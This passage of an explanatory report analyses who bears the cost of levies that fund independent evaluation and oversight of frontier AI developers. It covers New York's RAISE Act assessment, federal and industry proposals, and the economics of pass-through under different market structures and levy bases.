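# Who bears the cost of levies on frontier AI developers, and how such levies affect the market

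## What is an evaluation levy, and who would be charged?

An evaluation levy is a compulsory charge on AI developers that pays for independent testing or oversight of their models. It would apply to the few companies that train frontier models, the largest general-purpose AI systems. New York law and a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), both set the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Independent evaluators test these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and check whether the developer's safeguards work. This testing requires scarce specialists and a lot of computing power.

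So far developers have paid for much of this testing through private contracts, and philanthropists have covered some of the rest. New York has enacted a levy that takes effect on 1 January 2027. No charge of this kind has run long enough for anyone to measure its effect on prices or competition, so predictions have to draw on economic theory, data on the AI market and the record of similar charges on other industries.

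Under an evaluation levy, a public body or a common fund collects money from developers and decides how to spend it. When a developer instead pays a fee directly to an evaluator, it picks the evaluator, negotiates the price and can switch to another the next year. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, see a conflict of interest in such fees, because many evaluators are small and depend on the companies they assess. They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while it was supposed to be auditing Enron's books. With a levy, a developer can no longer shop around for a cheaper evaluator, and because the money is pooled, one developer may end up paying for the evaluation of another.

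A government can also require developers to buy evaluations without charging them a levy. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and the very largest to retain a federally licensed verification organisation that reports at least every six months. The developer would still choose the auditor and agree a price, but could not make the payment depend on the audit's result. Such a rule raises developers' costs, which they can pass on to customers as they can with a levy. The payment is still a fee rather than a levy, as this report uses the terms, because no public body or common fund collects it.

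### Who hands over the money and who ends up poorer

Suppose an airport charges taxi drivers $3 for every passenger they pick up at the terminal. The statutory incidence of the charge (who the law requires to pay it) falls on the drivers. If fares from the airport then rise by $2, passengers bear $2 of the charge. Drivers who rent their cabs may negotiate a lower rent because airport work now earns them less, which would shift part of the remaining $1 to the cab owners.

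The economic incidence of a charge is the fall in people's income or purchasing power that it causes, after prices, wages and investment have adjusted. The airport's rule doesn't determine whose income or purchasing power falls. Even a receipt that lists a $3 airport fee is weak evidence that the passenger bears it, because the driver may have lowered the rest of the fare to keep the passenger. Similarly, an AI company's decision to add a "safety surcharge" to its invoices, or its promise not to, is weak evidence of who bears a levy.

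### The chain along which a charge can travel

Several companies are usually involved in supplying an AI product. A chip maker such as Nvidia sells processors to a company that runs data centres. That company, often a cloud provider, rents computing power to a model developer, which uses it to train a model and then run it for customers. The developer sells access to the model directly or through a cloud reseller such as Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's Claude models. An application company buys that access and uses it to build a product, such as a program that checks contracts. The end user in this example is a lawyer with a monthly subscription. Firms that buy model access or computing power and build their own products on it, like the contract-checking company, are cloud customers.

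The model developer is in the middle of this chain, so it can pass the cost of a levy in either direction. It may raise its prices, and the reseller, the application company and the lawyer then each absorb some of the increase or pass it on. It may instead buy less computing power or press for cheaper contracts, which reduces the income of the data-centre operator and the chip maker. Any cost the developer doesn't pass on comes out of its investors' returns or its employees' pay. A developer is much less able to pass the levy on to customers if its model is open-weight, meaning that it publishes the trained parameters, because others can run the model without paying it.

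Several of the biggest firms hold more than one position in the supply chain. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models, resells other developers' models and sells finished products to the public. Amazon and Microsoft also design chips, run clouds, train some models and resell others. OpenAI and Anthropic sell chatbots to end users and model access to application companies, and they rent much of their computing power from the cloud companies that resell their models. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so a levy that cut either developer's profits would also cost its cloud suppliers' shareholders some money.

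The economic incidence of a levy is hard to observe. When Google's cloud division serves Google's model builders, there is no open-market price for the service. The cost of a levy could show up as higher subscription prices, higher cloud prices or slightly lower advertising profits, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

### New York's assessment

New York's charge is in section 1428 of the N.Y. General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, part of the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. It applies to large frontier developers, meaning those that develop a frontier model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue. The statute names no company, though Google, OpenAI and Anthropic presumably qualify. The law firm DWT reads the law as excluding companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models (*NY Overhauls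 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). So a cloud company owes nothing for reselling Claude, but it owes a share as a developer if it also trains its own frontier models and passes the revenue threshold.

The Department of Financial Services, which also regulates the state's banks and insurers, makes the assessment. Its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, runs the programme. Large frontier developers must cover the office's expenses in "pro rata shares". A pro rata assessment divides an agency's costs among the firms it regulates by a set formula, so the total depends on the agency's spending and does not grow automatically with AI sales. Section 1428 contains no formula, and its wording would allow equal shares or shares in proportion to revenue.

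The department may recover "all direct and indirect costs" of administering the law. A direct cost would be the salary of an official who reads incident reports. Indirect costs would plausibly include part of the department's rent, computer systems and legal staff. The department also licenses cryptocurrency firms, but a 2022 amendment lets it charge them only for expenses "solely attributable to regulating such persons", according to the background to its rule for those firms, *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 102.1*. AI developers have no such protection against paying towards shared overheads.

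Large developers also pay for some oversight of frontier developers below the revenue threshold, which pay nothing. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the office of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Handling those notices is part of the cost of administering the law, which only the large developers share.

For now, the money pays for oversight more than testing. The office receives incident reports and quarterly risk summaries, writes rules and, from 2028, will report each year to the governor and legislature. Developers still hire outside evaluators themselves, but a proposed successor law would require independent, state-licensed audits, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). If the state had to license and supervise auditors, the expenses covered by the levy would presumably grow,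 and the audits themselves would be an additional cost.

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the assessment. A company with its headquarters and data centres in California therefore owes the assessment if it offers its model to New Yorkers. The fines look small compared with being barred from operating in the state. After notice and a hearing, the office can impose $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file its statement or to correct false information in it, plus "an amount equal to the assessments owed". DWT treats this last item as recovery of the unpaid assessment. But the statute lists it among penalties, fees and costs that come on top of other liabilities, so it could also mean a second payment beyond the original debt. Paying late does not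 by itself trigger the daily fine.

The size of the charge is still unknown. A search in early December 2026 found neither an allocation rule for section 1428 nor a budget for DIGIT. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, a deputy director, only on 21 September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and large developers have until 1 January to register.

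To use invented figures, if the office cost $5 million a year and five developers split that equally, each would owe $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold and 0.01 percent for one with revenue of $10 billion. An office that tested models itself would cost far more. The assessment may not survive in its present form, since DWT regards the RAISE Act as a prime target for the federal government's campaign against state AI laws.

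### Who would pay under the main proposals

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would have an Under Secretary of Commerce collect fees from large frontier developers, a term the bill defines with its own revenue and spending thresholds. The fees need only be "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection", which deals with registration, so the clause resembles New York's only superficially. Developers would file a statement of their owners and contacts and renew it each year, and the Under Secretary would publish a list of those that had filed. A developer that had not paid the fee could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the country, and late payment would cost $10,000 a day.

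The compulsory charge would pay for keeping a register. The fee clause doesn't cover licensing the verification organisations or reviewing incident reports, so federal taxpayers would presumably pay for both. Developers would pay private fees for the audits, which are very likely the largest expense.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the leading AI companies each contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. When they wrote, in July 2025, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare this to the average audit fee of an S&P 500 company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and philanthropists could add to it.

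The plan includes no law requiring companies to pay, so it is a voluntary pool. If a company stayed out, the others would have a smaller fund or a larger bill. If a legislature made the contribution compulsory, it would become an evaluation levy, with capital spending as its levy base, the quantity on which the charge is calculated. Using capital spending as the base would affect who gets charged. A developer that rents its computing power does relatively little of the capital spending behind its models, because the cloud company builds the data centres. Unless the rules counted rented capacity, the levy would fall on firms that build their own.

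A third model comes from American finance, where the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded self-regulatory organisation, oversees brokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. He wrote that the body would need substantial funding, which would "likely mostly come from industry", to pay for technical talent and large-scale testing, but he gave no rate or formula. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass the assessment before being deployed in the United States. Models below the frontier would be exempt. If contributions became compulsory at that second stage, they too would be a levy.

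Later that month, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the financing was still undefined. They compared companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They propose using money from outside the industry to pay for writing the standards, and industry money to pay for shared testing infrastructure. Developers would then bear only part of the cost, even nominally, and taxpayers or donors would cover the rest.

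The companies have since moved ahead without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

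Membership rules were still undecided in September. The founders did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the plans. The working group had also not decided whether the authority would test models itself, which would largely determine its budget. A search in early December found no published funding terms and no evidence of a launch. The authority would have no legal power to compel payment, so it could collect only membership dues. Developers might still find these hard to refuse if large customers or insurers began to require the authority's approval.

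Each of these designs raises four questions. The first is who bears the cost after the developer adjusts its prices and spending. The second is whether the charge would keep new companies out by making it harder for them to train a frontier model. The third is which developers lawmakers should exempt, whether because of their size or because they give away their model weights. The fourth is which developers would avoid the charge by training or selling their models somewhere it doesn't apply.

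## How does economic theory predict who ends up paying?

Economists measure how much of a charge sellers pass on to buyers with the pass-through rate. This is the increase in price divided by the increase in the seller's cost of supplying each additional unit. At a rate of 0.6, a charge that adds one dollar to that cost raises the price by 60 cents. The rate depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to prices and on how many sellers compete. A levy that doesn't grow with sales doesn't raise the cost of supplying an additional unit, so economists analyze it differently.

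### Many small sellers

Suppose many small companies sell identical computing time at $100 a unit, and the government charges them $1 for every unit they sell. Suppose also that the price elasticity of demand is 1, meaning that buyers purchase 1% less when the price rises by 1%, and that the elasticity of supply is 3, meaning that sellers offer 3% more when the price they receive rises by 1%.

If the price rose by the full dollar, sellers would offer as much as before but buyers would want 1 percent less, and the unsold time would push the price back down. If the price stayed at $100, sellers would keep only $99 and offer 3 percent less, and the shortage would push the price up. The price settles at $100.75, where buyers pay 0.75 percent more and buy 0.75 percent less. Sellers keep $99.75, 0.25 percent less than before, so they cut what they offer by three times that, or 0.75 percent, which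 matches the drop in purchases. Buyers therefore bear 75 cents of each dollar and sellers bear 25 cents.

The same reasoning gives the general formula. If the pass-through rate is r, buyers reduce their purchases in proportion to r times the demand elasticity, and sellers reduce their output in proportion to (1 − r) times the supply elasticity. Setting the two equal gives:

r = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

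Whichever side of the market can cut back more easily bears less of the levy. If the elasticity of supply is 3 and that of demand is 1, for example, buyers bear 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or three quarters, of it. Buyers bear all of it if they would purchase the same amount at any price, and sellers bear all of it if they have a fixed stock and no other use for it. Sellers can usually adjust more over several years than over a month, because they have time to build data centres or let old ones close. In this model, buyers therefore bear more of a levy as time passes.

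The formula gives the same split whether the government collects the tax from sellers or buyers. Suppose it collects the dollar from buyers instead. A buyer who was willing to pay $100.75 in total will now offer the seller only $99.75, since another dollar goes to the government. Buyers and sellers end up with the same amounts as when sellers paid the tax. *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2013) extends this result and other principles of tax incidence to markets where sellers have power over prices.

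Real taxes don't always work this way. *Tax Incidence Anomalies* (Benzarti, 2024) reviews studies in which the split of a tax between buyers and sellers depended on which of them had to hand over the money, for instance because buyers overlooked the tax or sellers could evade it. It also finds that consumers bear most of an increase in value-added tax, while firms keep most of the benefit of a cut. In some cases this difference was still there a decade later. The textbook formula predicts that buyers' share is the same whether a tax rises or falls. A new levy is an increase, so this evidence suggests that buyers could bear more of it than the formula implies, and that prices might not fall back if a government later abolished it. But an evaluation levy may differ from value-added tax, which grows with every sale and usually covers a firm's competitors too.

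### Sellers with power over prices

Frontier developers are few and their products differ, so each has some control over its price. The extreme case is a single developer. Suppose it has a constant marginal cost of $20, meaning that each additional unit costs $20 to supply. Suppose also that demand is linear, with buyers taking 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price. The developer makes the most money by charging $60. It sells 40 units and earns $40 on each, or $1,600 in total.

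A levy of $10 a unit raises the developer's cost to $30 a unit. If the developer kept the price at $60, it would earn 40 × $30, or $1,200. If it added the whole levy and charged $70, it would sell 30 units at a margin of $40 and again earn $1,200. It earns the most at $65, where it sells 35 units at a margin of $35 and makes $1,225. The price has risen by $5, so the pass-through rate is one half. Each further $1 increase would lose another sale, and the developer would lose more on that sale than it gained on the remaining ones.

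The pass-through rate is different if demand has a constant elasticity of 3, meaning that a one percent price rise always loses 3 percent of sales, however high the price already is. The most profitable price is then always 1.5 times marginal cost. At a cost of $20 the developer charges $30, and at a cost of $30 it charges $45. A $10 levy therefore raises the price by $15, a pass-through rate of 1.5, because the developer applies its usual 50 percent mark-up to the levy too. It can do this because each additional one-dollar increase drives away fewer units than the last, whereas with linear demand each increase drives away the same number.

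Raising the price from $30 to $45 limits the developer's losses from the levy but still leaves it worse off than before. If $45 had been more profitable than $30 without the levy, the developer would already have been charging it.

The standard model for several sellers is Cournot's, from 1838, in which each firm chooses how much to sell while taking its competitors' output as given. With the same linear demand and $20 cost as before, four equal developers each sell 16 units at a price of $36. If all four pay a $10 levy, the price rises to $44, so they pass on four fifths of it. They have much less profit with which to absorb the levy than the single seller did, because competition had already reduced their margin to $16, compared with the single seller's $40. With linear demand and constant marginal cost, two equal competitors pass on two thirds and ten pass on ten elevenths.

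One formula from Weyl and Fabinger covers all these cases when marginal cost is constant:

r = 1 ÷ (1 + θ × k)

Here θ measures market power. It is 1 for a single seller, one divided by the number of firms for equal Cournot competitors, and close to 0 when there are very many firms. The shape of demand determines k, which is 1 for linear demand and −1/3 for a constant elasticity of 3. With that elasticity, four equal Cournot competitors would have a pass-through rate of about 1.09. More competition moves the rate towards 1, from below when demand is linear and from above when its elasticity is constant.

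The shape of demand is therefore as important as the number of developers, and economists know much less about it. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for Britain's competition authority, found very few studies that had estimated it. Weyl and Fabinger suggest looking at how much the product's value varies between customers. When it varies widely, demand tends to be curved and pass-through high. This might be the case for an AI model that is worth thousands of dollars a month to some programmers and almost nothing to others. Pass-through would be lower for a tool that saves every office the same hour of typing.

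When sellers have market power, the pass-through rate is not the buyers' share of the cost. Buyers and sellers together lose more than the levy raises, because high prices were already holding sales down and the levy reduces them further. For a small levy, the losses for each dollar collected are:

| Market | Buyers lose | Sellers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Many small sellers, elasticities of 3 and 1 | $0.75 | $0.25 |
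| Single seller, linear demand | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Single seller, constant elasticity of 3 | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| Four Cournot competitors, linear demand | $0.80 | $0.40 |

For each dollar of levy, a single seller loses a full dollar of profit even when it passes half of the levy on to customers, because the higher price also reduces its sales. A levy could therefore come entirely out of a developer's profits and still raise its customers' bills.

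These predictions assume that every seller pays the levy. If only one of the four Cournot competitors paid the $10, the price would rise by $2, to $38. That developer's sales would halve, from 16 units to 8, while each of the others would sell 18. In this model, the pass-through rate for a levy on one firm is the industry-wide rate divided by the number of firms. Oxera's *Pass-on at the interface of economics and law* (2019) also notes that a firm may absorb some or all of a cost that its competitors don't face. The firm can pass on more if products differ, because customers switch less readily. Under a levy with a size threshold, developers above the threshold can therefore pass on less when exempt developers sell a close substitute.

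### Levies of a fixed size

A lump-sum levy, unlike the per-unit levies discussed so far, does not change with a firm's output or revenue, so it gives a developer no reason to change its price in the short run. Marshall showed this in *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, with the example of a gas company that had a monopoly in its town. The company made £20,000 a year at a price of 30 pence per thousand cubic feet. It would have made £19,250 at 31 pence and £19,500 at 28 pence. A fixed tax of £10,000 reduces these profits to £10,000, £9,250 and £9,500. Because the tax lowers profit by the same amount at every price, 30 pence is still the most profitable price and the owners bear the whole tax.

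Marshall then replaced the fixed tax with one of 2 pence per thousand feet, which takes the same amount from the company if it charges 30 pence. Unlike the fixed tax, this one shrinks when the company sells less. The company would now make £10,000 at 30 pence and £10,083 at 31 pence, so it raises its price.

A levy is lump-sum in this sense only if the amount a developer owes does not depend on its prices or sales. Dividing an agency's budget equally among developers would nearly meet this condition, but dividing it in proportion to revenue would not, because a developer that sold more would owe more.

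Even a true lump-sum levy can later cost buyers money if it changes which companies are in the market. Suppose each of the four Cournot competitors earns $256 before fixed costs of $240, leaving a profit of $16. A lump-sum levy of $20 turns that profit into a loss of $4, and one developer leaves. With three sellers, the price rises from $36 to $40, and each survivor's profit rises to $140 after paying the levy. Buyers lose $248 in total, although the levy raises only $60.

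A levy can also keep a new developer out of the market. Suppose fixed costs are $170 instead. Without a levy, a fifth developer could enter and make a profit of about $8, and the price would fall from $36 to $33.33. With a $20 levy, it would lose money, so it would not enter and the price would stay at $36. Buyers would then pay $2.67 more per unit than they would without the levy, but anyone comparing prices before and after the levy would see no change.

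In both examples a firm was within a few dollars of breaking even. An assessment of $1 million is very unlikely to decide whether a company with billions in revenue keeps developing frontier models. It could matter to a company just over a revenue threshold, particularly if it also had to buy audits.

A levy may also reduce developers' investment, which could later leave customers with higher prices or fewer good models to choose from. A developer short of cash may have to drop a planned data centre, and one that would owe the levy only if it trained a frontier model can avoid it by not training one. But a developer that can borrow freely should still build any data centre that was worth building before, since a levy it owes anyway doesn't change the project's return.

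Buyers also bear the levy if a rule or contract ties prices to total cost. Oxera's *Pass on in regulated industries* (2018) describes cost-plus regulation, which lets a company collect enough revenue to cover its costs and a reasonable return. If the regulator accepts the levy as a cost, customers pay it, even if it doesn't vary with sales. No regulator sets AI prices this way, but a government contract that reimburses a developer's costs could have the same effect. RBB Economics adds that some firms set prices to earn a target return on their fixed costs, and that parties negotiating a contract may also consider fixed costs. Managers who price this way would pass on some of a levy that they would absorb under the textbook theory.

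### Pass-through along a chain of sellers

When several sellers stand between the developer and the end user, the overall pass-through rate is the product of the rates at each stage, as RBB Economics explain. Suppose a levy adds $1 to a developer's cost of supplying the model access behind one contract-checking subscription. The developer passes on four fifths of this by raising its price 80 cents. The application company passes on half of that increase, so the lawyer who subscribes pays 40 cents more. If the application company instead passed on 1.5 times its extra cost, the lawyer would pay $1.20 more, which is more than the levy itself.

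Each seller in the chain also loses sales and usually some of its margin, so the lawyer's 40 cents is only part of the cost to everyone downstream of the developer. The increase may look tiny to the lawyer. If the developer charged $10 for access and the subscription costs $50, the price of access rises by 8 percent and the price of the subscription by 0.8 percent.

Mergers and contracts can remove a stage. When one company owns both the model and the finished product, its product division normally treats the model's actual running cost as its own, so it counts the whole dollar when setting the final price. In the example above, the lawyer would then pay 50 cents more rather than 40. The same happens if the developer sells access at cost and makes its profit from a fixed annual fee. RBB Economics found little evidence on real companies, and that evidence shows no clear link between common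 ownership and pass-through.

### Suppliers, staff and investors

The elasticity formula also predicts how much of a levy a developer can shift backwards, onto its suppliers and staff, because the developer is the buyer in those markets. Suppose a levy costs developers $1 for each unit of computing time they use. Their demand for computing time has an elasticity of 2, and data-centre owners, who have few other customers for specialised machines, have a supply elasticity of 0.5. The developers' total cost per unit rises by 20 cents, because the owners accept 80 cents less. If the owners could easily rent the machines to somebody else at the old price, they would bear almost nothing. A researcher with three other job offers would also bear almost nothing. Suppliers and staff bear more of the levy when it covers all the large developers, because their alternative customers and employers are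 then paying it too.

France cut value-added tax on restaurant meals by about nine percentage points. Benzarti reports that he and Carloni found that customers got about 13 percent of the benefit and restaurant owners about 55 percent. The remaining third or so went to staff and to suppliers, who raised their prices. This was a tax cut in an industry very unlike AI, so we can learn little about a levy from the percentages. But a study of prices and profits alone would have missed the gains to staff and suppliers.

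Any part of the levy that the developer can't shift forwards or backwards falls on its investors. Most of that loss falls on whoever owns the shares when the levy becomes likely, because the share price drops then and later buyers pay less for the smaller profits. A lump-sum levy should fall almost entirely on these investors in the short run, because it doesn't make computing time or researchers less useful to the developer and so gives it no reason to use less computing time or hire fewer researchers.

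### How well do AI companies fit these assumptions?

The models above assume that a company maximises its current profit, charges for each unit and can supply as much as it wants to sell. All three assumptions may be false for an AI developer.

**Pricing below cost.** A developer may accept losses now because today's users will bring in profits later. Marshall noted that a gas company might charge less than its most profitable price to get households used to gas. A company already selling at a loss may still pass on some or all of a levy. In the earlier example of a single developer with linear demand and a cost of $20, suppose each unit sold today adds $90 to later profits. The developer's best price is then $15. A $10 levy on current sales raises that price to $20, so the developer still passes on half the levy. If the levy is permanent and also reduces the later profit from each unit to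 $80, the best price rises to $25, and the developer passes on the full $10.

A shortage of cash changes the prediction for lump-sum levies too. Kamphorst, Mendys-Kamphorst and Westbrock (2020), in *Fixed costs matter even when the costs are sunk*, model a firm whose current sales increase its future profits and which goes bankrupt if its current loss is too large. If its fixed costs rise far enough, it has to raise its price to survive. At a price of $15, the developer in the example sells 85 units and loses $425. If its investors will cover no more than $500, it has $75 to spare, so a lump-sum levy of $100 forces it to cut its operating loss to $400, which it can do by raising its price about 28 cents. Kamphorst and colleagues get a similar result when lenders charge a more indebted firm higher interest instead of letting it fail, provided the interest rate doesn't become much less sensitive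 to debt as debt grows. For a developer with plenty of cash or patient investors, the original prediction for lump-sum levies still holds.

Someone who pays a flat $20 a month for a chatbot pays nothing extra for one more question. Suppose the average subscriber uses two million tokens a month (tokens are the chunks of text that a model processes) and a levy costs the developer 10 cents per million. Serving each subscriber then costs an average of 20 cents more a month. How much of that the developer adds to the fee depends on how many people would cancel if the fee rose, rather than on how many would ask fewer questions. Any increase is the same for every subscriber, so light users pay part of the levy on heavy users' tokens.

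A fee of $20.20 looks odd, and changing prices takes effort, so the developer might well leave the fee alone for a year or two. It could instead tighten usage limits by one percent or send more questions to a cheaper model. Subscribers would then bear some of the levy even though the measured pass-through rate was zero. In a simple RBB Economics model of two firms competing on both price and quality, a rise in one firm's costs could push its price up or down. *Multiproduct Cost Pass-Through* shows that a monopolist selling several products may lower its prices when one product's unit cost rises, so a levy on one service might not raise that service's price.

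**Limited computing capacity.** Suppose the single developer would like to sell 40 units but has only enough computing power to supply 30. It charges $70, the price at which buyers want exactly 30. A levy of $10 a unit would reduce the amount it would like to sell to 35, which is still more than it can supply, so the price stays at $70 and buyers bear none of the levy. The price would rise only if the levy exceeded $20 a unit. If the developer rents its computing power, it may pass some of the levy back to the data-centre owner, who had been earning a premium from the shortage.

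The prediction is less clear if the developer keeps its price below $70 and rations access with waiting lists or usage limits. It could then raise the price without losing sales, and a levy might prompt it to do so. Capacity can also change over several years. A levy per unit makes new data centres less profitable, so companies may build fewer and buyers may pay more later.

Capacity limits also weaken the argument that competition forces developers to pass costs on. That argument usually depends on marginal cost being constant. Ritz (2023), in *Does competition increase pass-through*, finds that if marginal cost rises even modestly with output, more intense competition lowers pass-through, at least in the ordinary case where pass-through is below 100 percent. A developer would face rising marginal cost if it had to rent ever more expensive computing power to serve its last few customers.

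## How does the way a levy is calculated change who pays?

Suppose a government has to collect $100 million a year from three frontier developers. The first belongs to a conglomerate that builds its own data centres and makes a profit on AI. The second is a specialist AI company that rents most of its computing power and loses money. The third is a newcomer that sells cheap models and also loses money. The table uses invented figures to show what each would owe under seven ways of dividing the $100 million.

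| Levy base | Conglomerate | Specialist | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $33.3m | $33.3m | $33.3m |
| Models tested | 5 → $50m | 3 → $30m | 2 → $20m |
| Training compute, in units of 10^26 operations | 40 → $40m | 50 → $50m | 10 → $10m |
| Capital spending | $160bn → $80m | $20bn → $10m | $20bn → $10m |
| Tokens sold, in quadrillions | 45 → $45m | 35 → $35m | 20 → $20m |
| Revenue | $110bn → $55m | $80bn → $40m | $10bn → $5m |
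| Profit | $30bn → $100m | loss → $0 | loss → $0 |

The specialist's bill ranges from nothing to $50 million. These figures are what each developer pays directly. Whether it can pass the cost on to others depends on which of its decisions the levy makes more expensive.

### Bases that do not depend on sales

Splitting the levy equally raises only the cost of being a frontier developer. This is close to a lump-sum levy, so investors should bear it in the short run. As a share of revenue, the newcomer's bill is eight times the specialist's. Two developers could merge and owe one share instead of two, and a small developer could avoid the levy by staying below the scheme's threshold.

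A fee per model tested makes it more expensive to release another model. The fee in the example is $10 million, and a developer has already paid it by the time it sets the model's price, so investors again bear most of it. Customers can still lose access to useful models, because a developer that expected to earn $8 million from a model for chemists would no longer release it. Developers could also save money by releasing fewer and larger updates, or by presenting a new model as a version of one that has already passed. The rules would therefore have to define how much extra training makes a model new. The advantage of this base is that each developer pays only for its own tests.

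A levy on training compute makes large training runs more expensive, by $1 million for every 10^26 operations in the example. The developer finishes training before it sells anything, so this cost doesn't affect the most profitable price for the finished model either. The developer may respond by training smaller models or by pressing its cloud supplier for lower rent.

A developer could also get similar performance by using more computing power when the model answers questions, which a levy on training would miss. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimated that OpenAI used around 10^27 operations a year to answer queries, roughly the scale that the largest training runs were then approaching.

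Koivula and Tlaie's plan would charge developers 0.05 percent of their capital spending. That would add $5 million to the cost of a $10 billion data centre, which the developer would have to pay during construction, before the data centre earned anything. In the table, the specialist does half of the training but owes only a tenth of the levy, because it rents most of its computing power. A cloud supplier that also owed the levy as a developer might try to recover the money by raising the specialist's rent. Companies could also argue about which spending counts, since the same building can house AI chips and ordinary web servers.

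### A charge on each token

A levy on tokens adds to the cost of every unit sold, so the pass-through formulas for per-unit levies apply to it. Of the seven bases, it is the most likely to raise customers' prices. The example's rate of a tenth of a cent per million tokens is 0.04 percent of the conglomerate's average price of $2.44 per million, but 0.2 percent of the newcomer's average price of 50 cents. The newcomer therefore pays a fifth of the levy, though it earns a twentieth of the revenue.

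Tokens are also a poor unit of measurement. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, note that the number of tokens in a sentence depends on the language and on the software that splits up the text. A developer could reduce its bill by splitting text into longer tokens. Customers would cost more to serve if the software split their language into many short tokens.

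A levy set as a percentage of the amount billed to customers would avoid both problems, since the price of a token already reflects its size and the quality of the model. But that would be a levy on revenue, and it would raise nothing from people who use a chatbot for free.

### Dividing a fixed budget by revenue

Suppose the government divides a budget B in proportion to revenue. If a developer has revenue r and all the developers together have revenue R, it owes:

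bill = B × r ÷ R

Its market share, s, is r ÷ R. On average, it pays B/R for each dollar of its revenue. It pays less than this on an extra dollar, because that dollar increases R as well as r. Dividing the same budget by a larger total lowers the rate on all the revenue the developer already had, which saves it (B/R) × s. Subtracting this saving gives the developer's marginal rate, the amount it pays on one more dollar of revenue:

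marginal rate = (B/R) × (1 − s)

In the example, B is $100 million and R is $200 billion, so the average rate is 0.05 percent, or 50 cents per $1,000. The specialist, with a 40 percent share, pays 30 cents on an extra $1,000, while the newcomer, with a 5 percent share, pays 47.5 cents. The largest developers therefore have the weakest incentive to raise prices or limit sales because of the levy. A developer with the whole market would have a marginal rate of zero because it would owe the full $100 million whatever it sold, as with Marshall's fixed tax on the gas company.

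The formula applies only when the extra dollar is new to the industry. If the specialist wins $1,000 of business from the newcomer, R stays the same and the specialist's bill rises by the full 50 cents. If every developer's revenue doubles, nobody's bill changes.

A levy on revenue also has less effect on prices than a levy per token that raises the same amount. If a model cost nothing to run, the developer would charge whatever price brought in the most revenue, and a levy of a small percentage wouldn't change that price. The levy affects the price only because the developer has running costs that it can't deduct. At a marginal rate of 0.03 percent, the levy has the same effect on the specialist's pricing as a 0.03 percent increase in its running costs. For a $20 subscription that costs $10 a month to serve, this is 0.3 cents. The specialist's bill averages one cent per subscription, so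 even passing on the full 0.3 cents would recover less than a third of the levy.

With a fixed budget, one developer's departure raises the bills of the others, whatever base the levy uses. Suppose the specialist closes and its customers stop using AI. The newcomer then has $10 billion of the remaining $120 billion in revenue, so its bill rises from $5 million to $8.3 million even though its sales haven't grown. If the specialist's customers instead moved to the other two developers in proportion to their size, the newcomer would owe the same $8.3 million but would have $16.7 billion of revenue. Competitors must also cover the share of a developer that drops below a threshold or leaves the jurisdiction.

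The regulator would have to decide which revenue counts. New York includes affiliates' revenue when it decides which developers are large. If it also divided the levy that way, a conglomerate's advertising and retail sales would increase its share. With this method, if the conglomerate in the example had $400 billion in total revenue, it would owe $82 million instead of $55 million, and the specialist would owe $16 million instead of $40 million. The conglomerate would argue that it was paying for AI oversight out of its retail sales.

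A levy on revenue can also count the same money twice when one company resells another's model. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for access to another developer's model and the cloud company passes on $80, the two firms report $180 of revenue between them. If both are large developers, the levy would count the $80 twice unless the rules let the cloud company deduct it.

### How New York bills cryptocurrency firms

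Since 2023, the Department of Financial Services has billed cryptocurrency firms under a rule called Part 102, which is the best guide to how it might divide its assessment under section 1428 of the N.Y. General Business Law. Under Part 102, each firm pays an equal charge plus one that depends on its size.

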